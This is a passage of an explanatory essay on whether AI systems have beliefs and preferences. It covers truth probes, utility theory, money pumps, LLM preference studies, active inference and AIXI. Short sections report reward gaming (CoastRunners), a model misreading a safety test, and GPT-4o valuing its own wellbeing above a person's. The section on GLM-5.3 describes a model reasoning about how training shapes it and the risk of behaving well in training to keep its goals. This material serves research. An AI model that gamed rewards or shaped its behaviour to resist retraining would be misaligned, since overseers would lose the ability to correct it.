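Training a probe on more varied sentences would help, but it can't fully solve the problem. Researchers need training sentences already known to be true or false, and the true ones usually share other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most people in Western countries. A probe that detected either property would score the same as one that detected truth. The probes would differ on contested questions, such as whether most people benefit from multivitamins, but nobody has settled answers to check them against.

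Burns and colleagues tried to avoid needing correct answers by training a probe for coherence. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. This method also worked poorly on negations. Coherence alone is too weak because many properties other than truth have it. The statements that are true in some fictional world, for instance, are as consistent with one another as the statements that are true in ours.

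Marks and Tegmark also found some evidence against uniformity. The pattern separating true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. They used the Othello researchers' method to test whether a model uses such a pattern. They asked the model whether a statement was true and swapped the supposed pattern for "true" with the one for "false". If this makes the answers systematically worse, the model was probably relying on the pattern. But answering true-or-false questions is a narrow task. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a better sign: if an edit makes the model treat "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should stop recommending an umbrella in the rain.

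The table applies the four conditions to the experiments, most of whose authors didn't set out to test them.

| Experiment | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board, by Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues | yes | not tested | one game only | yes |
| Hidden processes, by Shai and colleagues in 2024 | yes | yes, for probabilities | one process per network | not tested |
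| Lists of numbers, by Sarfati and colleagues | yes | not tested | numbers only | yes |
| Secretly steered text, by Jerpelea | partly | partly | one hidden variable | not tested |
| Truth probes, by Azaria and Mitchell | only without negations | no | doubtful | not tested |

The evidence is strongest for small networks with a single subject, and much weaker for a general representation of truth in a language model.

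### Can a text predictor believe anything?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for beliefs in language models at all. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a language model by itself has no real knowledge, since basically all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system succeeds. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but true beliefs often helped them do so. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text.

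The Othello network, for example, was rewarded in training only for predicting moves, but it still learned to keep track of the board and rely on that record. This refutes the general argument but doesn't show that any particular language model has beliefs about the world. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may turn out to have none.

Other sceptics, such as Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, argue that a system trained only on text has no connection to the things its words are about. On this view, the Othello network's structure matches the board but isn't *about* any discs. Herrmann and Levinstein set this issue aside because they are interested in how beliefs track truth and guide action. The objection is weaker for an agent that can look things up and see the results of its actions.

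Another objection is that the four conditions are too strict. The uniformity condition mainly helps researchers, who couldn't read a representation that worked differently for every topic. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense. Nobody knows whether human brains store beliefs uniformly, and few people would stop attributing beliefs to one another if it turned out that brains don't.

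### Asking the model

Asking a model how likely it thinks something is would be much simpler, but the same conditions apply to its answers. Suppose a language model controls the parcel robot and gives a probability of 0.8 that the parcel is in room A. It should then give 0.2 for room B, and 0.8 again if asked whether the parcel is "somewhere other than room B". If its answers vary with the wording, there may be no single belief behind them.

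Consistent answers aren't proof of a belief either, because a model could learn to give consistent probabilities without using them for anything else. Developers also train chat models to give answers that people rate highly, and these may not best reflect the models' internal states. A model may also be answering as a character it is playing. Developers could reward a model for accurate probabilities using the same rule used to pay people for theirs, but this would train the model to give better answers rather than measure what it believed beforehand.

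Another check is whether the model's actions fit its answers, but inferring beliefs from actions requires knowing the model's preferences. If it gives 0.8 for room A and then sends the robot into room B, the 0.8 might not be its real belief, or it might not prefer to find the parcel. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly note, in discussing honesty, that true beliefs help a model whether its goal is to inform people or to deceive them. Bets can reveal people's beliefs because nearly everyone prefers more money to less.

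## What does it take for an artificial system to have preferences?

To infer an AI system's beliefs from its behavior, we have to know its preferences. A preference is a ranking of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes, that guides choice. Researchers can test separately whether a system has a consistent ranking and whether that ranking guides its choices. A language model may rank outcomes consistently whenever asked, yet act in ways unrelated to the ranking.

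### Goals, rankings, utilities and rewards

As Russell and Norvig's taxi illustrated, a *goal* only separates satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones. A *ranking* puts outcomes in order. For the parcel robot, finding the parcel is best, giving up is second, and entering the wrong room is worst. This ranking is enough to keep the robot out of a room it knows to be empty, but it doesn't determine whether the robot should enter a room that probably contains the parcel. The robot needs a *utility function* to decide that, because it has to know how much better one outcome is than another. A utility function measures this by giving each outcome a number.

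A *training reward* is also a number, but it differs from a utility. In reinforcement learning, the training process uses rewards to score a system's actions and adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The figures +10, 0 and −20, which the designer of the parcel robot typed into its software, are the robot's utilities because it uses them to choose. A trained system, by contrast, may contain nothing that corresponds to the rewards used to train it.

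### What a gamble reveals

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences amount to a utility function. Their theorem is about *lotteries*, which give each possible outcome a probability. Entering a room that has an 80% chance of containing the parcel is a lottery, and so is giving up, which has one certain outcome. Levine states the theorem with four axioms:

- *Completeness.* The agent can compare any two lotteries. It prefers one of them or is indifferent.
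- *Transitivity.* If it likes a first lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third.
- *Continuity.* Tiny changes in probability don't abruptly reverse its preferences. However much the robot dislikes the wrong room, some risk of it is small enough to be worth taking for the parcel.
- *Independence.* Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one it prefers. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a porter brings the parcel or the robot's own choice counts. The robot should choose as it would have done without the coin.

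If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function *u* such that the agent likes lottery *L* at least as much as lottery *M* exactly when

Σ *L*(ω) *u*(ω) ≥ Σ *M*(ω) *u*(ω),

where the sums run over all outcomes ω. The agent then chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, whether or not it calculates anything. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, much like a temperature scale.

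A choice between a sure thing and a gamble is enough to find the parcel robot's utilities. Let finding the parcel have utility 1 and entering the wrong room utility 0. We offer the robot a choice between giving up and entering a room that contains the parcel with probability *p*, and raise *p* until it switches from giving up to entering. If it switches at 2/3, the utility of giving up must be

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3.

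The original reward table gives this result, because 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 20 = 0. A more cautious robot might switch only at 0.9. It ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but giving up has a utility of 0.9. On the table's scale, with +10 for the parcel and 0 for giving up, the wrong room has a value of −90 for this robot. If both robots have an 80% chance of being right and can't take another reading, the first will enter and the second will give up.

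### Money pumps

The theorem assumes the axioms, so it gives no reason to expect that a real system will satisfy them. The usual reason is that an agent that violates them can lose for certain. Suppose the robot can use one of three charging docks. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, in each case by enough to pay one point for the better dock. It starts with A and accepts three offers:

| Offer | Dock afterwards | Points paid so far |
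|---|---|---|
| Swap A for C | C | 1 |
| Swap C for B | B | 2 |
| Swap B for A | A | 3 |

It now has the dock it started with and three points fewer, and the trader can begin again.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson requires such an argument to show that an otherwise rational agent would end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face. The simple pump doesn't meet this condition if trading stops at the first refusal. A robot that knew about all three offers would foresee that if it swapped C for B, it would then pay to swap B for A. Because it prefers C to A, it would pay one point for C and stop there. A convincing pump needs a sequence of offers that also works on agents that look ahead.

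An agent can also refuse to trade, and few traders are cunning enough to exploit its inconsistencies. Levine's version of the argument doesn't need such a trader. Competition may eliminate systems with exploitable inconsistencies, so that the survivors look like utility maximisers even if nobody designed them that way.

AI safety researchers have often made the stronger claim that "coherence theorems" prove any agent must either act as an expected-utility maximiser or risk following a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than another strategy available to it. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorems they cite don't prove this. Much of the dispute is about completeness.

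Suppose the robot can fetch either a patient's medicine or a court document, and has no preference between them. If it were indifferent, one extra point for the medicine would make it prefer the medicine. But even with the extra point, the robot has no preference. Its preferences are incomplete because it can't compare the two options precisely enough for one point to matter.

This looks exploitable. A robot might swap the medicine with the extra point for the document, then swap the document for the medicine without the extra point, losing a point for nothing. Thornley answers that the robot can adopt a rule never to choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the medicine with the extra point, it would then refuse the medicine without it and keep the document. This never requires the robot to act against its preferences, because it has none between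 the document and the medicine.

Other rules work less well. John Wentworth suggested that such an agent should trade only for something it strictly prefers. Thornley points out that this fails when the better option comes second. Suppose the robot starts with the plain medicine and is offered the document, and it will be offered the medicine with the extra point only if it accepts. Under Wentworth's rule, it refuses the first swap and never gets the extra point. Thornley's rule allows the first swap, and the robot has a good reason to make it if it knows the second offer will follow.

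One reader answered that the money pump for transitivity, combined with a theorem from statistics about undominated decision rules, amounts to a coherence theorem. Thornley replied that the money pump rules out only cyclic preferences. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C, has intransitive preferences without a cycle.

Thornley seems to be right that an agent can avoid guaranteed losses without having complete preferences. The rule for doing so requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, so a robot without memory couldn't follow it. But a system can have preferences without having a utility function, so failing to fit one doesn't show that it has no preferences.

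### The same actions, the opposite preference

To find the parcel robot's utilities from its choices, we had to assume that it chooses well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much depends on this assumption. The paper is about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but its argument applies to any agent.

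"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) splits an agent into a reward function *R*, which represents what it wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns wants into a policy π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy, and any policy is compatible with any reward function, because one can always define a planner that produces that policy no matter what the agent wants.

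Suppose we have watched the parcel robot for so long that we can predict its every move. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

- it wants the parcel and always chooses the best action;
- it wants to avoid the parcel and always chooses the worst action for doing so;
- it wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

The second explanation works because any planner *p* has an opposite, −*p*, which responds to a reward as *p* would respond to the negative of that reward. The two minus signs cancel, so (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

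More observation won't help tell the rational robot from the perfectly mistaken one, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the robot's whole policy. Changing the robot's circumstances won't help either. If someone rewires its motors and tells it about the change, the perfectly mistaken robot will adapt as reliably as the rational one.

Complexity gives little reason to reject the second explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this measure, the second explanation is only slightly more complex than the first, since it adds little more than two minus signs. The explanation with no wants is likely to be simpler than a realistic account of a person's desires and biases. These results hold only for a "reasonable" programming language, because one could design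 a language in which the true explanation is a single character.

The consequences could be serious for a machine that tries to help someone. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function that fits that person's behaviour and under which the machine falls short of the best possible performance by at least half as much as the worst possible performance would.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we reject the idea that the robot is trying to avoid the parcel because we make assumptions about how agents think, which we can't get from its behaviour alone. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Researchers who study language models have to choose which ones to make. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, assumes that a model usually favours options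 with higher utility and sometimes picks at random. This is sensible, but it rules out from the start a model that always chooses against its preferences.

### Why a system need not want its reward

The problem remains even for trained systems, whose developers know exactly what reward they used, because the reward doesn't determine what the system ends up pursuing. Suppose someone trains a parcel robot in a building where the room with the parcel is always the only one lit. A robot that pursues the parcel and a robot that pursues lit rooms will get the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the first. They will behave differently only when someone leaves a light on in a room without the parcel.

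Levine cites experiments by Lauro Langosco and colleagues that found this kind of failure, called *goal misgeneralisation*. In the best known, an agent learned to play the video game CoinRun and was rewarded for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still got past obstacles skilfully, so it hadn't simply broken down in unfamiliar conditions.

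The CoinRun agent learned to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for, even though the reward was right. This differs from a badly chosen reward. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course, because it found it could get a high score by crashing round in circles. That agent did what its reward favoured, but its designers had rewarded the wrong thing.

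A system could also learn to pursue reward itself, but its behaviour would then depend on what it believed would be rewarded. OpenAI describes how a model may recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, yet wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for following every instruction. Someone who saw only the model's compliance might think it wanted to do something dangerous, when it was trying to earn reward and had misunderstood what the test rewarded.

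### Asking language models to choose

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions about what it prefers, so they can at least check whether its answers are consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid striking the Earth. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

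They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they treated its utility for an outcome *x* as a bell curve with average μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The probability that it chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. If one set of utilities predicts most of a model's choices, the choices are coherent.

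Larger models were more coherent. Their preferences were firmer, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one with the charging docks. Choosing at random within each pair would have made a quarter of the triples cycles. The larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, which matters because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about gambles.

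Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to the choices that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made between different numbers of people. Some of the resulting exchange rates were disturbing. They calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. GPT-4o might well have denied this if asked outright.

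These results show that the answers have a structure, but it is less clear whose preferences they express. Mazeika and colleagues also told a model to answer as various American politicians. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez were nearly identical (a correlation of 0.98), while those for Sanders and Donald Trump were almost unrelated (0.13). So one network can produce very different values on request, and a chat model's usual answers may also express the preferences of a character. To attribute the ranking to the model itself, we would want evidence that it persists when the role changes, or at least that it guides what the model does in its usual role.

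Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence that the rankings guide choices. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is better evidence than another choice between "A" and "B", but the questions are hypothetical, so the model gives up nothing by answering.

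### What happens when the model can decline to choose

The wording of the questions doesn't explain the results. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, and put the questions after long passages of programming work. The rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same.

When a model had no firm preference, the order of the options affected its answer. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome that was, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt offers no option for it. When they averaged over both orders, such answers became a 50–50 split, and the utilities fitted the rest of the model's choices much better.

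Letting the model say that it has no preference has a larger effect. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of lives from different countries with two rating scales. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a midpoint, as Mazeika and colleagues had found, but consistently valued all the lives equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked about their preferences, and did so between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

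The forced choices may still reveal a preference. A person who claims to like two colleagues equally but always sits next to the same one probably has a preference. But a neutral answer could mean that the model is indifferent, that its preferences are incomplete, or that its developers trained it not to rank human lives. Averaging over both orders treats the first two cases alike. As the extra point for the medicine suggests, improving one option slightly and asking again could separate them. An indifferent model should now choose the improved option, while a model with incomplete preferences may still have no preference. A model trained to avoid the subject might also stay neutral, so this test would work best on outcomes that nobody finds sensitive.

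### Preferences that cost something

If a ranking guides choice, a system should work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Using much the same method as Mazeika and colleagues, they first fitted utilities for policies and for saving various numbers of people or animals. The utilities predicted 94% of choices that hadn't been used to fit them.

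They then gave each model a writing task, such as an essay or a translation, as an entry in a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. One version of the prompt named an outcome that the model ranked high, and the other named one that it ranked low. Three other language models, which had no information about the outcomes, judged which of the two texts was better.

| Comparison | How often the first text won, leaving out ties |
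|---|---|
| Outcome ranked high against outcome ranked low | 51% |
| Prompt urging the model to do well against ordinary prompt | 77% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) against "a skilled" one | 61% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 41% |

How highly the models ranked an outcome made no detectable difference to their work, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't produce better work than having nothing at stake. The models could have done better, because they did when the prompt urged them to. For instance, urging lengthened their reports on technical incidents by about 66 words, while a highly ranked outcome lengthened them by fewer than two. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays didn't change the result.

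The models may have had the preferences but not believed that any sponsor would pay. An agent works for a prize only if it thinks the prize is real, so an experiment on preferences has to control for beliefs. The models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, which is some evidence against this explanation. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse writing may be a milder form of refusal. They also didn't test the most capable models.

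Other experiments have found some effect on behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman describe a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task leads to a donation, how long models persist depends on who will receive it. Persistence is a better sign of a preference than an answer to a question, because carrying on takes extra steps. The evidence would be stronger if each model's ranking of the recipients, measured beforehand, predicted both how long it persisted for each one and how it behaved in unrelated tasks.

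### Reasoning about future training

An agent that cares about its goals has a reason to stop others from changing them. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes what may be an early sign of this in the Chinese language model GLM-5.3. While reading transcripts of standard tests, Højmark and Newman noticed that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape future models. For example, it considered that a bad action now could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later. They hadn't tried to produce this reasoning, and it appeared in tests that didn't mention training or future models.

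GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals, and pursue them afterwards. But they suspect that GLM-5.3's reasoning grew out of how it had learned to reason about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning.

The transcripts show that the model can connect its present actions with its later behaviour, but written reasoning doesn't establish a preference for keeping certain goals. The reasoning may not have produced the action, and the word "occasionally" doesn't specify what the model does the rest of the time. OpenAI found similar reasoning in one of its internal models, which sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce and at other times considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway.

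An experimenter could look for a preference by giving a model the same task under two conditions, one in which it has good reason to think its answer will be used for training and one in which it doesn't. If the model prefers to keep a goal, it should accept a lower score in the first condition when training on a high-scoring answer would remove that goal. It should protect the same goal in this way across different tasks, and stop when it learns that the training can't affect the goal.

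## How are beliefs and preferences turned into a decision?

A probability for each room and a preference for finding the parcel don't yet determine what the robot should do. Decision theory combines them in one rule, which is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. If *b*(*s*) is the agent's probability for state *s*, and *u*(*s*, *a*) is the utility of taking action *a* in that state, then

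EU(*a*) = Σₛ *b*(*s*) *u*(*s*, *a*).

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are the usual reason for averaging utilities rather than, for example, considering only the worst case. At even odds, entering a room has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 and giving up has 0, so a robot without a scanner should give up.

By this formula a reading is worth −1, so the robot should never take one. The formula leaves out the choices that the robot can make afterwards. For an agent that will choose again, the rule becomes

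*V*(*b*) = maxₐ [ Σₛ *b*(*s*) *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σₒ P(*o* | *b*, *a*) *V*(*b*′) ],

where *V*(*b*) is the most the agent can expect to score from belief *b* onwards, and *b*′ is the belief that Bayes's rule gives after observation *o*. *V* is 0 once the task has ended.

### Solving the parcel robot

If the robot gives the likelier room probability *p*, entering it is worth

10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20.

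When one room leads by two readings, *p* is 16/17 and entering is worth 8.235. Suppose the robot always enters at that point. Let *V*₀ be the value at even odds and *V*₁ the value when one room leads by one. The first reading always puts one room ahead, so

*V*₀ = −1 + *V*₁.

With one room ahead, *p* is 0.8. The next reading names the same room with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Otherwise the two readings cancel and the robot is back at even odds. So

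*V*₁ = −1 + 0.68 × 8.235 + 0.32 × *V*₀.

Solving the two equations gives *V*₀ = 5.29 and *V*₁ = 6.29.

We assumed the robot should stop at a lead of two, so we have to check whether stopping earlier or later would be better.

| Lead | Probability of the leading room | Value of entering it | Value of another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −5 | 5.29 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 4 | 6.29 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 8.24 | 7.78 |
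| 3 | 0.985 | 9.54 | less than 9 |

Entering at a lead of one is too early, because it is worth 4 and reading on is worth 6.29. At a lead of three, another reading can't be worthwhile, since it costs a point and the parcel is worth only 10. At a lead of two, another reading agrees with probability 13/17, which makes it worth

−1 + 13/17 × 9.54 + 4/17 × 6.29 = 7.78.

This is less than 8.24, so the robot should enter.

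### What a reading is worth

The *value of information* is how much better an agent can expect to do if it sees an observation before deciding, not counting any penalty for making the observation. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) takes this definition from 1960s work on decision analysis. At even odds, a scanner that was always right would be worth 10 points to the robot, because the robot would find the parcel instead of giving up. One reading from the real scanner, with no further readings allowed, is worth 4 points.

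Now suppose one room leads by two and the robot can take only one more reading. If the reading agrees, entering is worth 9.54, and if it disagrees, entering is worth 4. The average is

13/17 × 9.54 + 4/17 × 4 = 8.24,

exactly what entering was worth without the reading. The robot would learn something, but it would enter the same room whatever it learned, so the reading is worth nothing. Information has value only through the choices it changes. If the robot could keep reading after a disagreement, it might eventually choose the other room, and the extra reading would then be worth 0.54, still less than the point it costs.

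Wei shows that the value of information is never negative, since an agent can always ignore the information and act as it would have without it. But the agent has to interpret the information correctly. If the scanner is right only 60% of the time but the robot assumes 80%, the robot will lose about 3 points per parcel on average and would do better to give up at the start.

Wei also considers an agent that updates its beliefs as observations arrive, but plans as though it won't update them. The parcel robot would then expect its odds to stay even after every reading, so it would never take one. It would give up immediately and score 0, so the whole 5.29 comes from planning for what it could learn.

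### Goals as predictions

*Active inference*, a theory that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain, values information directly. Its agents have no utility function. A goal is a probability distribution *g* over observations, which gives high probability to the observations the agent wants. Levine's example is a creature that gives nearly all its probability to a body temperature of 37°C. It finds cold surprising, and puts on a coat. The agent scores each policy π by its *expected free energy*,

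*G*(π) = Σₜ E[ −log *g*(*o*ₜ) ] − Σₜ *I*(*s*ₜ; *o*ₜ),

and chooses a policy with a low score. The first term is how surprising the expected observations would be if the goal were a forecast. The second is how much the agent expects each observation to reduce its uncertainty about the hidden state.

For the parcel robot at even odds, that uncertainty is 1 bit. After one reading, its probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits. So one reading reduces the uncertainty by 0.28 bits.

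To compare bits with points, we need an exchange rate. Suppose the goal distribution makes each point worth λ bits, and the robot looks only one step ahead. Entering a room reveals where the parcel is, which is worth a full bit at even odds. Reversing the sign, so that higher is better, gives these scores:

| Action at even odds | Expected points | Information in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a reading | −1 | 0.28 | 0.28 − λ |
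| Enter either room | −5 | 1 | 1 − 5λ |
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot takes a reading only if λ is between 0.18 and 0.28. It gives up if λ is higher, and if λ is lower it enters a room at random to find out whether the parcel is there, although this knowledge is useless because the task is then over. Even with λ at 0.25, it takes only one reading and then enters the room it indicates, so it averages 3 points per parcel instead of 5.29.

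A robot can avoid these mistakes by looking further ahead and giving its preferences more weight. Wei describes a "sophisticated" version of active inference in which the agent plans with the beliefs it will hold after future observations. A policy's score is then its ordinary value plus a bonus for information, and the bonus matters less as λ grows. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) shows that active inference maximises expected reward in the limit where the preferences outweigh everything else.

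### The dark room

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is a debate among a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher over the objection that agents that act to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston answers that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as its sensations. An animal that expects a varied environment will find the dark room very surprising and leave, while animals adapted to caves will stay. Similarly, if the parcel robot gives up, the result is perfectly predictable, but it is unlikely under a goal distribution that favours finding the parcel.

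Thornton worries that this answer makes the theory true by definition, because whatever an animal does, one can say the animal was built to expect that behavior. Friston accepts the circularity and compares it to natural selection, where organisms exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist. The worry is less serious for an artificial agent, because its designer writes down *g* before seeing what the agent does. But *g* is then an ordinary statement of what the designer wants, and the theory hasn't explained where the goal came from.

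### Is the difference only notation?

Both accounts use a world model and a belief state, and they largely agree about preferences too. As Levine points out, if we set *u* = log *g*, minimising the first term of the score is the same as maximising expected utility. Any bounded utility function over observations can be rewritten as a goal distribution in this way. A utility function can also depend on hidden facts, such as whether the parcel is really in the robot's basket or only appears to be, which a goal about observations alone can't express. (Some versions of active inference add preferences over states.)

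The information term makes active inference different from scoring actions only by their results. Suppose two robots enter room A and both find the parcel, but only one was unsure beforehand where it was. A utility function over results gives both the same score, while active inference scores the unsure robot's action higher because that robot learned more.

One reason to include this term is that it can replace a lot of planning. A utility maximiser has to work out how each observation might affect its later choices, while an active-inference agent gives the observation a bonus. Wei proves that an agent with the bonus has a smaller worst-case shortfall, compared with the best policy, than one that ignores future observations. But a smaller worst-case shortfall doesn't guarantee a better score. The proof also assumes that every step yields at least 2 nats of information (about 2.9 bits),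 so it doesn't cover the parcel robot, which never has more than one bit to learn.

The bonus did help in experiments reported in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026). The agent had to learn how its environment worked while trying to control simulated machines, and it got no useful reward until it found the goal. By its tenth attempt, it kept a pendulum upright 75% of the time and a pole on a moving cart upright 89% of the time. It did better on both than four standard reinforcement-learning methods, including one with an exploration bonus tuned separately for each task. Without the information terms, the same agent failed to reach the goal on three of the four tasks, including the pendulum, although random actions sometimes reached it.

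The agent without these terms maximised expected reward but didn't plan for what it might learn, much like the parcel robot that gives up immediately. The experiment therefore supports the bonus as a practical shortcut, but it doesn't show that an ideal utility maximiser would explore too little.

Researchers still disagree about whether expected free energy follows from the principles of active inference. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) finds that ordinary probabilistic inference needs two corrections to produce it, one that rewards information and one that turns predicting actions into choosing the best policy. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) derives a version of active inference that doesn't use expected free energy.

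### AIXI

The parcel robot knows the rules of its task. *AIXI*, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, starts without knowing how its environment works and considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives a sequence of observations and rewards, following actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, the weight

Σ 2^−ℓ(*q*),

where the sum runs over all programs *q* that output exactly that sequence when given those actions, and ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations. It then applies the expected-utility rule as the parcel robot does, averaging over what it might observe next and choosing the best action at each step.

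AIXI would learn quickly. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, cite a result about Solomonoff induction, the prediction method on which AIXI is based. If a predictor that already knew the true process would make *E* errors, this method makes at most about *E* plus a constant multiple of √*E*. AIXI also has the highest possible expected reward if the environment is drawn at random using AIXI's own weights. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this fairly trivial because it is essentially how AIXI is defined.

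No computer can run AIXI. To calculate the weights, it would have to determine which programs output a given sequence, but some programs never finish, and no general procedure can identify all of them. Leike and Hutter prove that a computer can't even approximate AIXI by revising its answer until it settles on the right action, even if nobody has to know when it has settled. One reason is that two actions may be equally good, and the computer's estimate of which is better could keep switching forever. This kind of approximation becomes possible if we accept any action within a small margin of the best and define long-run value slightly differently.

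So AIXI can be a standard for good decisions, but it can't describe how any real agent makes them, because no real agent can carry out the whole calculation. Its definitions of belief, preference and expected utility still apply. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this framework the best current understanding of machine intelligence in the limit, but adds that it has arguably not been the main influence on modern AI. Leike and Hutter note that planning in POMDPs is also undecidable in general, so knowing the rules of the environment doesn't remove the difficulty. The parcel robot's problem was easy to solve only because everything the robot needed to remember fitted into one small number.

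### Good enough

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, argued in the 1950s that people rarely look for the best option. They decide what would be good enough, consider options one at a time, and take the first that qualifies. Simon called this *satisficing*. The standard can fall when acceptable options are hard to find and rise when they are easy to find.

The parcel robot could satisfice by entering the first room it thinks is at least 90% likely to contain the parcel. It would then enter at a lead of two and score 5.29, the best possible, without solving any equations. With a threshold of 75%, it would enter after one reading and score 3. With a threshold of 95%, it would wait for a lead of three and score 4.69.

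A threshold that suits one kind of task can fail in another. If the penalty for entering the wrong room were 200 points instead of 20, the robot with the 90% threshold would lose 5.29 points per parcel on average. A robot that used the expected-utility rule would calculate that entering at a lead of two was no longer worthwhile. A person or a learning process has to set the threshold, and we still need expected utility or something like it to judge whether it is set well.

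If a limited agent tries to maximise expected utility minus the utility it loses by thinking, it faces a regress, because working out how long to think also takes thought, and so does deciding how long to spend on that. In the 1990s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided this regress by evaluating whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the same environments. The rule "read until one room leads by two, then enter it" is bounded-optimal on almost any machine that can run it, because it gets the highest possible score with hardly any calculation.

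Active inference allows for limited computing power in a different way. Levine explains that its agents approximate exact Bayesian beliefs by choosing the closest match from a set of simpler distributions.

An agent can therefore have beliefs and preferences that together guide what it does without comparing all its options or storing a utility for each. It doesn't have to choose the best action every time, since no person would count as an agent by that standard.

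### An agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that limited computing power is only part of the problem. They compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei, who is like AIXI, is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller, can hold all of it in his head, and never has to think about his own brain. Emmy, like every real agent, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same materials, and her decisions are among the facts about it.

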